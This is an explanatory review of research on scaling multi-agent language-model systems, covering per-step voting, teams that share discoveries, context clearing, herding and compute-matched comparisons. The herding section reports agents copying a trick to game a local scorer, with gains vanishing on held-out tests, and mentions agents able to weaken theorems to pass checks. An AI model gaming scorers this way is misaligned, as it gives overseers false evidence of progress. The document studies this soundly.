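If three agents do every step independently and the majority answer is used, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err. This has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The 50% length rises to 2,326 steps. Tripling the compute per step therefore multiplies the length by 34, and this factor is the same for any other chance of finishing because ln t cancels. Voting raises accuracy on a single step only from 99% to 99.97%, so most of the 34-fold gain comes from the all-or-nothing scoring of the whole task.

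It also depends heavily on independence. If half of all errors are ones that every voter makes together, the three agents last only 136 steps:

| Voters per step | No shared errors | 10% of errors shared | 50% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 2,326 | 558 | 136 |
| 5 | about 70,000 | 688 | 138 |
| Any number | No limit | 693 | 138 |

If the voters share a fraction c of their errors, extra votes can't extend the task length by more than a factor of about 1/c. A 34-fold gain therefore requires c to be below 3%.

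The constant error rate is a simplification too. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it for agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves alone aren't enough to determine whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

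In controlled tests, models often do worse on each step when the task is long. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a dictionary. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. Its accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task continued. Models made more new mistakes when the researchers planted mistakes in their earlier answers, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Zhao found that asking reasoning models for twice as many steps lowered their accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. Giving each step a fresh, short context should therefore help even without voting.

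### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the stack is on another peg. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

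Each "agent" was one call to a model and made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The agent replied with its move and the resulting position, and the next agent received both from the reply that won the vote.

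A step ended when one answer had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has a single rival, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, compared with 298 times in a million for a simple majority of three votes. The lead-by-three rule needs only slightly more votes, 3.06 on average, because the first three usually agree and settle the step. Voting continues only when they split two to one, a result that would end a majority vote.

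The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. At p = 0.99, a 90% chance of finishing requires a lead of 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion.

Voting works only if the steps are small, because two votes agree only if they match exactly. If each agent makes m moves before the vote and gets each move right with probability p, the compute needed per move to get a usable vote rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

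Meyerson and colleagues also used what they call red-flagging, discarding any reply that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It was more useful for reducing shared errors, leaving fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

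The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more overall. In two trial runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. With k = 3, the system got all 1,048,575 moves right in the full run.

At one error per thousand steps, the same calls without voting would have had a 50% chance of completing about 700 steps without an error. However, the success was a single run, which shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate after voting is below about 3 in a million. The formula predicts about one in a billion, so the run is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it closely.

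Step 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other, suggests how the method could fail. In the sample replies, the agents that got it wrong read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. They thought disk 14 was on top when it was disk 2, and so made an illegal move with disk 13. Two of these replies chose the same wrong move but wrote down the resulting position differently. Under the strict matching rule they counted as separate answers, which helped the right answer by splitting the votes against it.

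### A puzzle with harder steps

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the experiment, describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan". The plan alone does not explain the success, because *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy still collapsed on long lists of Hanoi moves when the prompt gave the exact algorithm. It also matters a great deal that Hanoi's steps are about equally easy.

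Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same lead-by-three voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n checkers swap sides along a single row. They again supplied the strategy. These are the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini over 50 runs, with their own method, LEAD, in the last column:

| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
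| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 11 checkers per side, voting multiplied the success rate by 5.4 while using 3.1 times the tokens. The measured gain was superlinear, with an exponent of 1.5, but far below what the theory predicts. A 14% success rate over 143 moves implies an average error rate of about 1.4% per move. If the errors had been independent and evenly spread, voting would have raised success above 99.9%.

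The errors clustered on a few moves. On the larger boards, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, typically by leaving out a checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position. Taking more votes on such a move makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The method therefore failed on a task of fewer than 200 steps, although it had completed another with a million.

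LEAD gets past some of these moves by changing the question when the ordinary votes disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before, and the system uses those predictions as votes on the disputed move. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when asked for it directly, but every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD used about four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. Different models struggled with different moves, so a mixed group of voters might do better than copies of one model, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

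Extra tokens may also help more when one agent uses them to reason than when they are used for voting. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues compared these two uses in the small model Gemma3 12B, with the same number of tokens per turn. A majority vote over many immediate answers was only slightly better than one immediate answer, and much worse than one answer with written reasoning.

### When the agents have to find the steps

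Most real work does not come with a list of steps. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents work out the steps themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each part before combining the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved all the five-digit multiplications and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what one agent managed. The result is encouraging, but multiplication has textbook decompositions that the model has surely seen, and the splitting stopped after five levels, which allows a few dozen subtasks at most.

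*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to office work such as processing financial documents. A planner breaks the job into a tree of small actions, and several different models vote on each one. The researchers, who work for the agent software company Lyzr, report a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. That figure equals an assumed error rate of 5% divided by their target of 3.4 errors per million. Confirming such a low rate directly would take nearly 900,000 checked actions with no failures. Their proof also assumes that voters err independently. It covers only actions with one right output that someone can check objectively, a condition that choosing a plan rarely meets.

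Voting on each step of a task can leave a wrong plan in place. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which trains agents to delegate parts of a problem, notes that rewarding solved subtasks does not test whether they were the right subtasks to create. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 56 of the runs it lay in a plan or policy, so going back to an earlier state would only have repeated it. Voting on each later action would not have fixed those faults either. A vote on the plan itself might have caught some of them, if the voters did not all favour the same bad plan.

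### Reliability, length or capability?

The 34-fold gain in length is superlinear in compute per step, with an exponent of 3.2, but sublinear in total compute. One agent makes 69 calls to reach its 50% length, while three voters together make 6,978 calls to reach theirs. That is 101 times the compute for 34 times the length, an exponent of 0.76. Meyerson and colleagues' rule has a higher exponent, but it is still below 1. In the earlier example, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles the required lead, so total compute rises 2,000-fold for 1,000 times the length.

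For a task of fixed length, the chance of finishing grows superlinearly by any of these measures of input. A single agent with a 1% error rate finishes a 2,326-step task about 7 times in 100 billion attempts. Three such agents voting on each step finish it in half of their attempts, using three times the compute. Independent attempts at the whole task would need about ten billion agents, and a perfect way to check which attempts succeeded, to match that rate. Voting on steps can beat the limit on independent attempts because it removes errors before they accumulate.

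We learn little about teams from this result, though. Meyerson and colleagues call it a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that no single agent working in one long context could have solved the problem. But their agents pass on only the last move and the position of the disks. One agent that cleared its context after every move and answered each question at least three times would do the same thing. A single agent could also write a short program that prints the solution, as Pushkin and Abbé note that models can.

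The superlinear gain is therefore in reliability. Voting makes longer tasks possible when the steps are known and the model usually gets each one right, but it does not help the model solve harder steps. A single call already made the right Hanoi move about 999 times in 1,000. On a research problem where the key idea appears in only one attempt out of a hundred, a vote would discard it.

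## Sharing discoveries during a search

Agents that share discoveries while they work can spread an idea that only one of them finds, as long as a verifier shows that it is better than what they already have. In the most direct test of this, Park and colleagues compared team@k, the result of k agents that communicate, with best@k, the best result of k agents that don't.

### How the agents communicate

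The agents in a team run on the same model, receive the same prompt, and share a file system. Nobody assigns them roles. At the start, each agent tries to create a numbered folder, called a slot. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so every agent ends up with a different slot. In its slot, each agent writes down the approach it will try and what it will deliberately not assume. If an agent with a lower-numbered slot has already chosen the same approach, the agent with the higher number must pick another.

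Each agent then repeatedly makes a change, scores it and records the score. It adds findings and failures to shared logs, which its teammates can read at any time. Agents are instructed to spend part of their effort trying to disprove the leading idea. An agent should keep its own approach unless a teammate's approach has a clearly better measured result, its own is blocked, or time is running out. Even then, it should keep one real difference, such as a parameter. After three attempts without an improvement, it should switch to a different kind of solution.

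Most of these rules are instructions an agent could ignore. Some, such as never stopping while time remains and switching after three failures, would also help an agent with no teammates. Park and colleagues don't report giving solo agents the same advice, so the prompt may account for some of the advantage they measured.

### Results on the grid games

In ARC-AGI-3, each agent plays its own copy of the game. It can learn how a level works from a teammate's notes, but it still has to clear the level itself. On every level, each agent can make up to five times as many moves as a human player needs. Agents that get too far ahead have to wait for the others to catch up, which gives the others time to read their notes before using up their own moves. A team succeeds if any member finishes the game.

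Each team size had 20 runs on each of the 25 games. Teams of three finished the game in 4.6% of runs and teams of five in 8.0%, compared with 1.4% and 2.2% for the same numbers of independent agents. The teams of five won on only four games:

| Game | Solo wins in 64 runs | best@5 | team@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |

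The effect on progress was broader. Teams of five got further on average than the best of five independent agents on 18 of the 25 games and less far on 7. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, on LP85, and the largest loss was 0.85.

Communication also improved the average team member's performance. Agents in a team of five had an average official score of 8.9%, compared with 3.8% for a solo agent and 8.8% for the best of five independent agents. An agent that reads how a level works can clear it in few moves, which greatly raises its official score.

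Park and colleagues varied the number of moves on LP85 and SB26, two games where communication had helped. On SB26, five independent agents cleared the first level 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a team. The team led from the second level onwards and finished the game in 15% of runs, compared with about 8% for the independent agents. A single agent with five times the usual moves never finished. But the 15% represents only three wins, and the 8% comes from one win in 64 solo runs, so the evidence from LP85 is much stronger.

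When five agents had to split one agent's allotment of moves between them, they did worse than that agent alone. They cleared no level beyond the first on LP85 or the third on SB26. With so few moves each, they probably had little worth sharing. Across all the games, independent agents were also ahead of agents that shared discoveries until each agent had written about 400,000 output tokens.

### Do the gains compound?

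Park and colleagues suggest that the gains "compound with scale", because matching a team of three took 13 independent agents, or 4.3 times as many, and matching a team of five took 33, or 6.6 times as many. Their data give three different exponents for the step from three agents to five:

| Result | Input | Growth of result | Growth of input | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-agent equivalent, 13 to 33 | Agents, 3 to 5 | 2.54 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
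| Solve rate, 4.6% to 8.0% | Agents, 3 to 5 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 1.1 |
| Solve rate, 4.6% to 8.0% | Output tokens, 8 to 24 million | 1.74 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The first exponent is higher than the second because independent attempts have diminishing returns. Between 13 and 33 independent agents, the solve rate grew with an exponent of only about 0.6, so a group of independent agents has to grow 2.5-fold to match a 1.7-fold rise in the team's solve rate. Dividing 1.1 by 0.6 gives roughly 1.8. Even a team whose solve rate grew in proportion to its size would have an exponent of 1.7 by this measure.

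The estimate of 33 equivalent agents is also sensitive to single solo wins. Thirteen independent agents already win FT09 about three-quarters of the time, and most of the gain from adding more agents comes from AR25 and SB26. One more solo win on either of those two games would have lowered the estimate to 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64.

The third exponent is the lowest because total tokens grew faster than team size. Each agent wrote about 2.7 million tokens in a team of three and 4.8 million in a team of five. One likely reason is that each level has its own allowance of moves, so agents that clear more levels play for longer.

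But the reported token figures are inconsistent. Park and colleagues also write that teams of both sizes used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. Five independent agents should use about 1.67 times as many tokens as three, so the teams' use should have grown by about the same factor, which would make the exponent 1.1. They also report that the 13 and 33 independent agents used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched, which implies that the teams' tokens roughly doubled, for an exponent of 0.8. The gain relative to token use could therefore be anything from clearly sublinear to roughly linear.

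The middle exponent, 1.1, uses the simplest measures, but it is uncertain too. It compares 23 wins in 500 runs with 40 in 500. If we hold the 25 games fixed and count only the chance variation between runs, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 1.6. The interval would be wider for a new set of games, because so few of these 25 produced any wins.

The average also combines two very different patterns. On FT09, teams of three already won 18 of their 20 runs and teams of five won all 20, so the maximum of 20 wins limited the exponent to 0.2. On the other 24 games combined, wins rose from 5 to 20, which gives an exponent of 2.7, though the starting count of five is small. A different mix of easy and hard games would have given a different overall exponent.

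Two team sizes can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Adding the solo agent as a third point suggests growth is slowing, since the exponent for solve rate falls from 2.0 between one and three agents to 1.1 between three and five. The evidence that communicating agents beat the same number of independent ones is much better than the evidence that their advantage keeps compounding.

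Wang and colleagues have since extended the comparison to ten agents, using a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, and twelve tasks. For team sizes from two to nine, the average team beat the best of the same number of independent agents in 48 of 65 combinations of task and size. A single team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. They agree that a team's advantage over the same number of independent agents grows with size, up to ten, but this comparison doesn't show that a team's result grows faster than its number of agents.

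### A relay of ideas in a packing problem

Polyomino packing shows how one agent's discovery can become useful when another agent uses it. Polyominoes are shapes made of equal squares, like the pieces in Tetris. The agents write a program that packs between 100 and 10,000 of them into as small a rectangle as possible. The program has two seconds for each of 70 hidden cases, and its score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. Agents can submit programs as often as they like.

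The best run was by three agents using Sonnet 4.6, which had three hours. Park and colleagues reconstructed it with the help of another model:

1. The first agent arranged the pieces in rows, then placed them along the upper edge of the filled area. The second put each piece in the lowest free position. These methods stalled near 0.80, because they left enclosed gaps that later pieces could not fill.
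2. The first agent noticed the gaps and proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most occupied squares. Its program was slow, and the score hardly moved for about half an hour.
3. The second agent read the proposal in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. After it made the program faster, the score reached nearly 0.87.
4. The second agent then had the program try every orientation of each candidate piece. This had been too slow before, and it took the score past 0.90.
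5. The third agent counted contact with the walls of the rectangle as well, which rewarded pieces that fit snugly into corners. Further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

The best solo agent also tried maximising contact, and other teams considered searching every orientation but had trouble with the time limit. This team did better because a second agent took over a good idea that the first had failed to make work.

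The best of 60 solo runs scored 0.883, and the earlier record was 0.894. The 20 team runs used the same total agent-hours as the 60 solo runs. With 72 hours and Opus 4.6, the better of two four-agent teams reached 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of twelve solo runs. With Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding scores were 0.910 and 0.891.

These results are all from best runs. Reporting the best run makes sense when the aim is to set a record, but it is little evidence of how a typical team performs. Luck clearly mattered, since three Sonnet agents with three hours beat four with 72 hours. The score also can't show a superlinear gain, because an agent at 0.883 is already close to the maximum of 1.

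A newer model scored nearly as high working alone. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran GPT-5.6-terra on the version of the problem in Frontier-CS, the benchmark that supplied the task above. Its solo runs averaged 88.6 out of 100, and the best scored 94.3. The team's record therefore shows what sharing added to Sonnet 4.6, but a score almost as high was possible without sharing.

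### Adding up the fastest stages

In a simple model of how a relay saves time, a task has three stages, which would take one agent 1, 6 and 2 hours and another agent 5, 1 and 4 hours. Working separately, the faster agent finishes after nine hours. If they share each result as soon as either has it, each stage takes only as long as the faster agent needs for it, and they finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

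In general, let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for stage j, with k agents and m stages. Park and colleagues compare

T_best = min over agents of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

T_team = (min over agents of X_i1) + … + (min over agents of X_im)

When agents share discoveries, a different agent can make the advance at each stage, so no single run has to go well from start to finish, as one must when agents work independently. The model assumes that sharing has no overhead, that every agent can continue from the shared result and that the verifier recognises each advance.

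They then assume that discoveries arrive at a constant rate λ for each agent. One agent takes m/λ on average to finish, and the team takes m/(kλ). The average speedup is therefore exactly k, which is linear.

The chance of finishing by a deadline can still grow superlinearly with the number of agents. Suppose a search has ten stages that each take one agent an hour on average, and the deadline is five hours. One agent meets the deadline 3.2% of the time, at least one of five independent agents meets it 15% of the time, and a team of five that shares discoveries meets it 99.98% of the time. The team has five times as many agents as the single agent but succeeds about 31 times as often. This is another threshold effect, like the all-or-nothing scores for long tasks.

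In this model, one agent with 25 hours would do exactly as well as five agents with five hours each. The tests on LP85 don't fit that prediction, since a single agent with five times the moves did far worse than the team. The opposite test doesn't fit either, since five agents splitting one agent's moves did worse than the single agent.

The first mismatch suggests that an agent working alone gets stuck, so it becomes less likely to make a discovery the longer it works. If so, a team benefits from having several separate contexts as well as from doing more work. The second mismatch probably arises because agents spend some of their effort coordinating.

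### Compressing an image classifier

Park and colleagues also tested a longer research task. Agents had 96 hours to make the smallest program they could that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4% accuracy. The size included the code and the numbers the classifier had learned.

A team of four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol got the program down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. The team was behind for about the first hour. After that it stayed ahead, even when compared at equal total output tokens, so extra tokens don't explain the difference.

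Here too, the agents combined one another's work. One agent found a network that reuses the same filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Later, that agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. If the agents had been working independently, the larger version would have lost to the smaller one. But it contained a saving that the best version lacked, and combining the two brought the size to 1,959 bytes. A teammate then saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the numbers.

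The result comes from a single team run, so it can't show how often a team would win. The human record the team beat, 2,461 bytes, is also a weak baseline. The researchers set it themselves by retraining and compressing an open-source model, and they call it the best result they know of.

The final accuracy was also not a held-out result. Agents couldn't see the test images, but they could submit versions repeatedly and learn each one's accuracy on them. The winning program scored 99.41% on 10,000 images, one image above the threshold. With enough attempts, some versions will pass partly by luck. The solo agents could also submit repeatedly, but agents in a team can share a lucky version with each other.

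### A task without scores along the way

Sharing brought no advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded 52.5% of the time, two independent agents 62.4%, and two communicating agents 60.7%. The independent pair was credited with a task if either agent solved it. The gap between the pairs is about one and a half tasks, and each pair ran the benchmark only twice, so the result is best read as no measurable difference.

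Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a reliable score during the work. The official check runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks available earlier can be incomplete. When agents had to set up a mailing list, for example, the check they could run covered signing up, but the official one also tested announcements and leaving the list. In their model, a task like this has only one stage (m = 1), so the formulas for T_team and T_best are identical and sharing saves no time.

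The comparison also favoured the independent agents because they produced two separate answers and only the better one counted. The team had to agree on one final state, so one agent could spoil the other's work. Even without this disadvantage, a team of two could not have doubled a success rate of 52.5%, since that would exceed 100%.

### Plateaus and forgetting

If agents get stuck because of what is in their context, clearing it should help whether or not they have teammates. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four optimisation tasks. Single agents, independent agents and communicating teams all slowed down as their histories grew. In one set of team runs, the typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and reasoning per attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000.

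Some agents gave up. On a task to make a program run in fewer clock cycles, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns that produced no new version, and almost all of those turns ended with the agent saying it had reached a plateau. One agent said 1,710 cycles was the practical limit, but it later got to 1,644, and a team reached 1,077. The advice never to stop in Park and colleagues' prompt therefore looks more important, and it would be worth giving to solo agents too.

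Forgetting means deleting every agent's conversation and every version except the best, then restarting from that version. Four communicating agents that did this three times had the best average on all four tasks. For the same money, they beat four independent agents by 10% on average and a single agent by 22%. Neither the independent agents nor the single agent used forgetting, so these figures combine the effects of communication and forgetting.

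A smaller experiment on one of the tasks, a programming contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, separates the two better. From the same stalled position, agents either continued or forgot, and then made 30 more attempts each. Scores are in thousands, and the last column applies the average gain to the starting score:

| | Start | Gain from continuing | Gain from forgetting | Score after forgetting |
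|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 881 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 920 |
| Four independent agents | 984 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1,053 |
| Communicating team of four | 952 | 1.4% | 9.2% | 1,040 |

Forgetting cost little more than half as much as continuing, because the agents no longer had to reread a long history. Tan and colleagues conclude that forgetting works best with a team, because the team gained the most. But the team also started from a lower score, and the independent agents still finished slightly ahead. The experiment had three repetitions, and the team's gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so the results are too noisy to distinguish the team from the independent agents.

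A fresh start and communication can work together, as they did on the clock-cycle task, where a team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the reset, one agent tried a much larger change, which at first made the program slower and eventually only matched the old result. The agent then added a small trick from a teammate's version, and the combined program ran in 1,136 cycles.

Cai and colleagues got large improvements without messages between agents. Their method clears the conversation but keeps all the files, starts four copies from that point and continues with whichever scores best. At equal compute on 13 tasks, it averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best of four independent agents and 0.47 for one long run. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the conversation alone raised a single agent's score from 0.45 to 0.55. Ordinary compaction,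 which replaces the history with a summary, was not enough to get stuck agents to make progress again.

A single agent that never clears its context is therefore a weak baseline for judging a team. One agent may get some of the team's apparent advantage by occasionally clearing its context and continuing from its best result.

### Herding in larger teams

Sharing discoveries helps only if agents then try different things. When they all follow the same lead, which is called herding, they duplicate one another's work. Park and colleagues include herding in their model by treating k agents as g independent groups. The average speedup then falls from k to g, so a team of 32 agents that splits into four groups, each following a single lead, would be only four times as fast as one agent.

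Agents seem prone to this. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received, a few songs came to dominate for reasons that had less and less to do with their appeal. The agents were generally far more susceptible to this than people in similar experiments, and less able to correct themselves. They had no score to consult, though, so one might expect a good verifier to protect a team.

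Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, ran teams of 32 coding agents on a hard optimisation problem and changed only whose attempts and scores each agent could see. With full visibility, agents copied the best program they could see. More than half of them settled on versions of a single program in about half the time it took in a sparse network, where each agent saw three or six others. The winning program was only slightly ahead when the others adopted it, so small early differences may have determined the whole team's direction.

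The fully visible teams then stopped improving on a held-out test, while the sparse teams kept improving. From then on, the sparse teams gained 5 to 16 times as much as the fully visible teams. The ratio is large partly because the stalled teams gained so little. Each condition also had only three or four runs. A smaller set of runs with another model and another problem showed the same pattern.

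Full visibility also spread cheating. Once one agent found a way to game the local scorer, nearly every other agent copied it, and over 90% of the resulting gains disappeared on the held-out test. This happened in all four fully visible runs, while sparse networks stopped the spread in 12 of 13 runs. A team that adopts whatever scores best spreads a trick that a majority vote would probably have ignored because only one agent used it. The agents still converged early when Bakker prevented overfitting, so cheating was not the only cause of early convergence.

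A stricter verifier can block some of these tricks. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), teams of agents share a wiki that contains the best verified solution to each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. Agents can edit the files they work on, so they could make a theorem easier to prove by weakening it. To prevent this, an external checker compares every submission with a fixed copy of the original problem. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming allow such a strict check.

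The results for 32 agents are compatible with the gains in small teams. In a team of five, each agent sees four others, about as many as in Bakker's sparse networks, and is prompted to keep its approach distinct. Wang and colleagues found that once a team had reached its best size, starting another team worked better than adding members. At 50 and 100 agents, they split the agents into separate teams of ten instead of putting them all on one forum, and compared these teams with the same total number of independent agents.

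## Comparisons at equal compute

Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents split into ten separate teams with 100 independent agents on 12 tasks. Every agent worked for 12 hours, so the two sides used equal agent-hours. The best team beat the best independent agent on 10 of the tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. With only ten agents on each side, the lead was 10%. A single team of 100 did worse than the ten small teams on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

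The gap was widest on a formal mathematics task, in which agents write proofs that a computer can check. A team of ten agents averaged 23.2 points out of 100, more than the 19.0 expected from the best of 100 independent agents. But one agent averaged 3.5, so the team of ten scored only 6.6 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.82 in the number of agents. On the other 11 tasks the exponent was below 0.4, though on several of them the maximum score was too low to allow a tenfold rise.

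Selection explains why ten small teams did better than one large one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is about 1.5 above it. A single team of 100 makes one attempt, so it gains nothing from selection. Ten teams gain about one standard deviation less from selection than 100 independent agents, so they do better if the average team beats the average agent by more than that. On the machine-learning task scored out of 100, the average team needed a lead of 1.4 standard deviations because the teams' scores varied less than the agents', and its lead was 2.3.

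Adding teams also had diminishing returns. Going from one team of ten to two teams of ten raised the expected best score by about 13%, which corresponds to an exponent below 0.2.

### What can be held equal

Agent-hours are only one of the quantities that a comparison can fix. Fixing any one of them leaves others free to vary:

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | How much text the agents read |
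| Thinking tokens | Messages, tool results and final answers, none of which count |
| Dollars | The amount of computing that a dollar buys from each model |
| Tool calls | The size of each call, from a one-second check to an hour of training |
| Verifier calls | The work that goes into each submission |
| Hours on the clock | Nearly everything, since ten agents can do ten times the work |

Suppose one agent reads a 30,000-token task description and writes 100,000 tokens. A team of five agents writes the same total, 20,000 tokens each, but each agent reads the description and another 20,000 tokens of messages, so the team reads 250,000 tokens. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the single agent costs $1.59 and the team costs $2.25. If the team did the same reading on a budget of $1.59, it could write only 56,000 tokens. A team that outperforms the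 single agent at equal output might therefore do worse at equal cost.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* proposes counting the tokens in each message twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. If five agents in a chain each use 2,000 tokens for their own work and pass on four 500-token messages in total, the work uses 10,000 tokens and the messages use 4,000, so the single agent used for comparison should get 14,000. It should also be the best single-agent system available at that budget, which may not be the one the team uses for its members.

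*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* sets out to equalise compute, but its figures leave doubt about what was equal. The shared budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. If every system used all of it, a single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn, while a hybrid team, which took six times as many turns, had only about 110. The paper also describes the extra turns as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's, which can't be right if the tokens were equal. Either the teams could do very little reasoning in each turn or they had more compute than the single agent. A loss is stronger evidence against a team if it had more compute.

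Matching systems by price can also skew a comparison. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight teams of ten agents on Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. On the formal mathematics task, the best of the eight teams scored 52.0 and the best of the five GPT agents scored 47.9. The teams won on four of the eight tasks in this comparison. However, the small model was priced at the hardware cost of its computing time and the large one at its retail price per token, which probably favours the teams.

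Samway and colleagues chose not to match budgets, because telling a lead agent when to delegate doesn't determine how much it will spend. They instead report how many points a team gains over a solo agent per extra $100. Teams that used workers only for planning gained 3.8 points per $100, while teams that used them throughout gained 1.4. This is a good way to rank teams, but it doesn't show that a team was the best use of the money, because the solo agent was never given the extra money.

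A comparison doesn't need equal budgets when the cheaper side does at least as well. The planning-only teams scored about as high as the teams that delegated everything, at half the cost, so adjusting for budget could not favor full delegation.

### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens between single-agent and multi-agent systems and also gave a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do better. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing a piece of information can't make it reveal more about something else. For example, a detective can't learn more about a crime from a summary of a witness statement than the full statement contains.

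Let C be everything that a single agent has in its context, M the messages that members of a team pass to one another, and Y the right answer. If the messages depend only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is simple. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and then apply whatever rule the team uses to get from the messages to an answer. The lowest error rate that anyone could reach with C is therefore no higher than the lowest with M.

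The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook things in long or messy contexts, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that the inequality doesn't show whether a badly used context beats a good set of messages. They predict that teams will catch up as the context gets worse.

By the same theorem, an agent's own reasoning adds no information to the question and documents it started with, yet reasoning clearly helps models answer. The theorem limits what an ideal reader could work out, and a model with 1,000 tokens to think is far from ideal. The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members bring in new facts by searching the web or running experiments. It gives a reason to expect losses when agents pass on summaries, but it can't predict which system will do better in practice.

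The experiments are more informative. Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with limits of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question. They tried five kinds of team, including debates between two agents, sequential teams, in which a planner splits the question into steps for workers to take in turn, and ensembles, in which a judge picks one of several separate answers. The workers shared the limit between them. These are the average accuracies over all models and both sets of questions:

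| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

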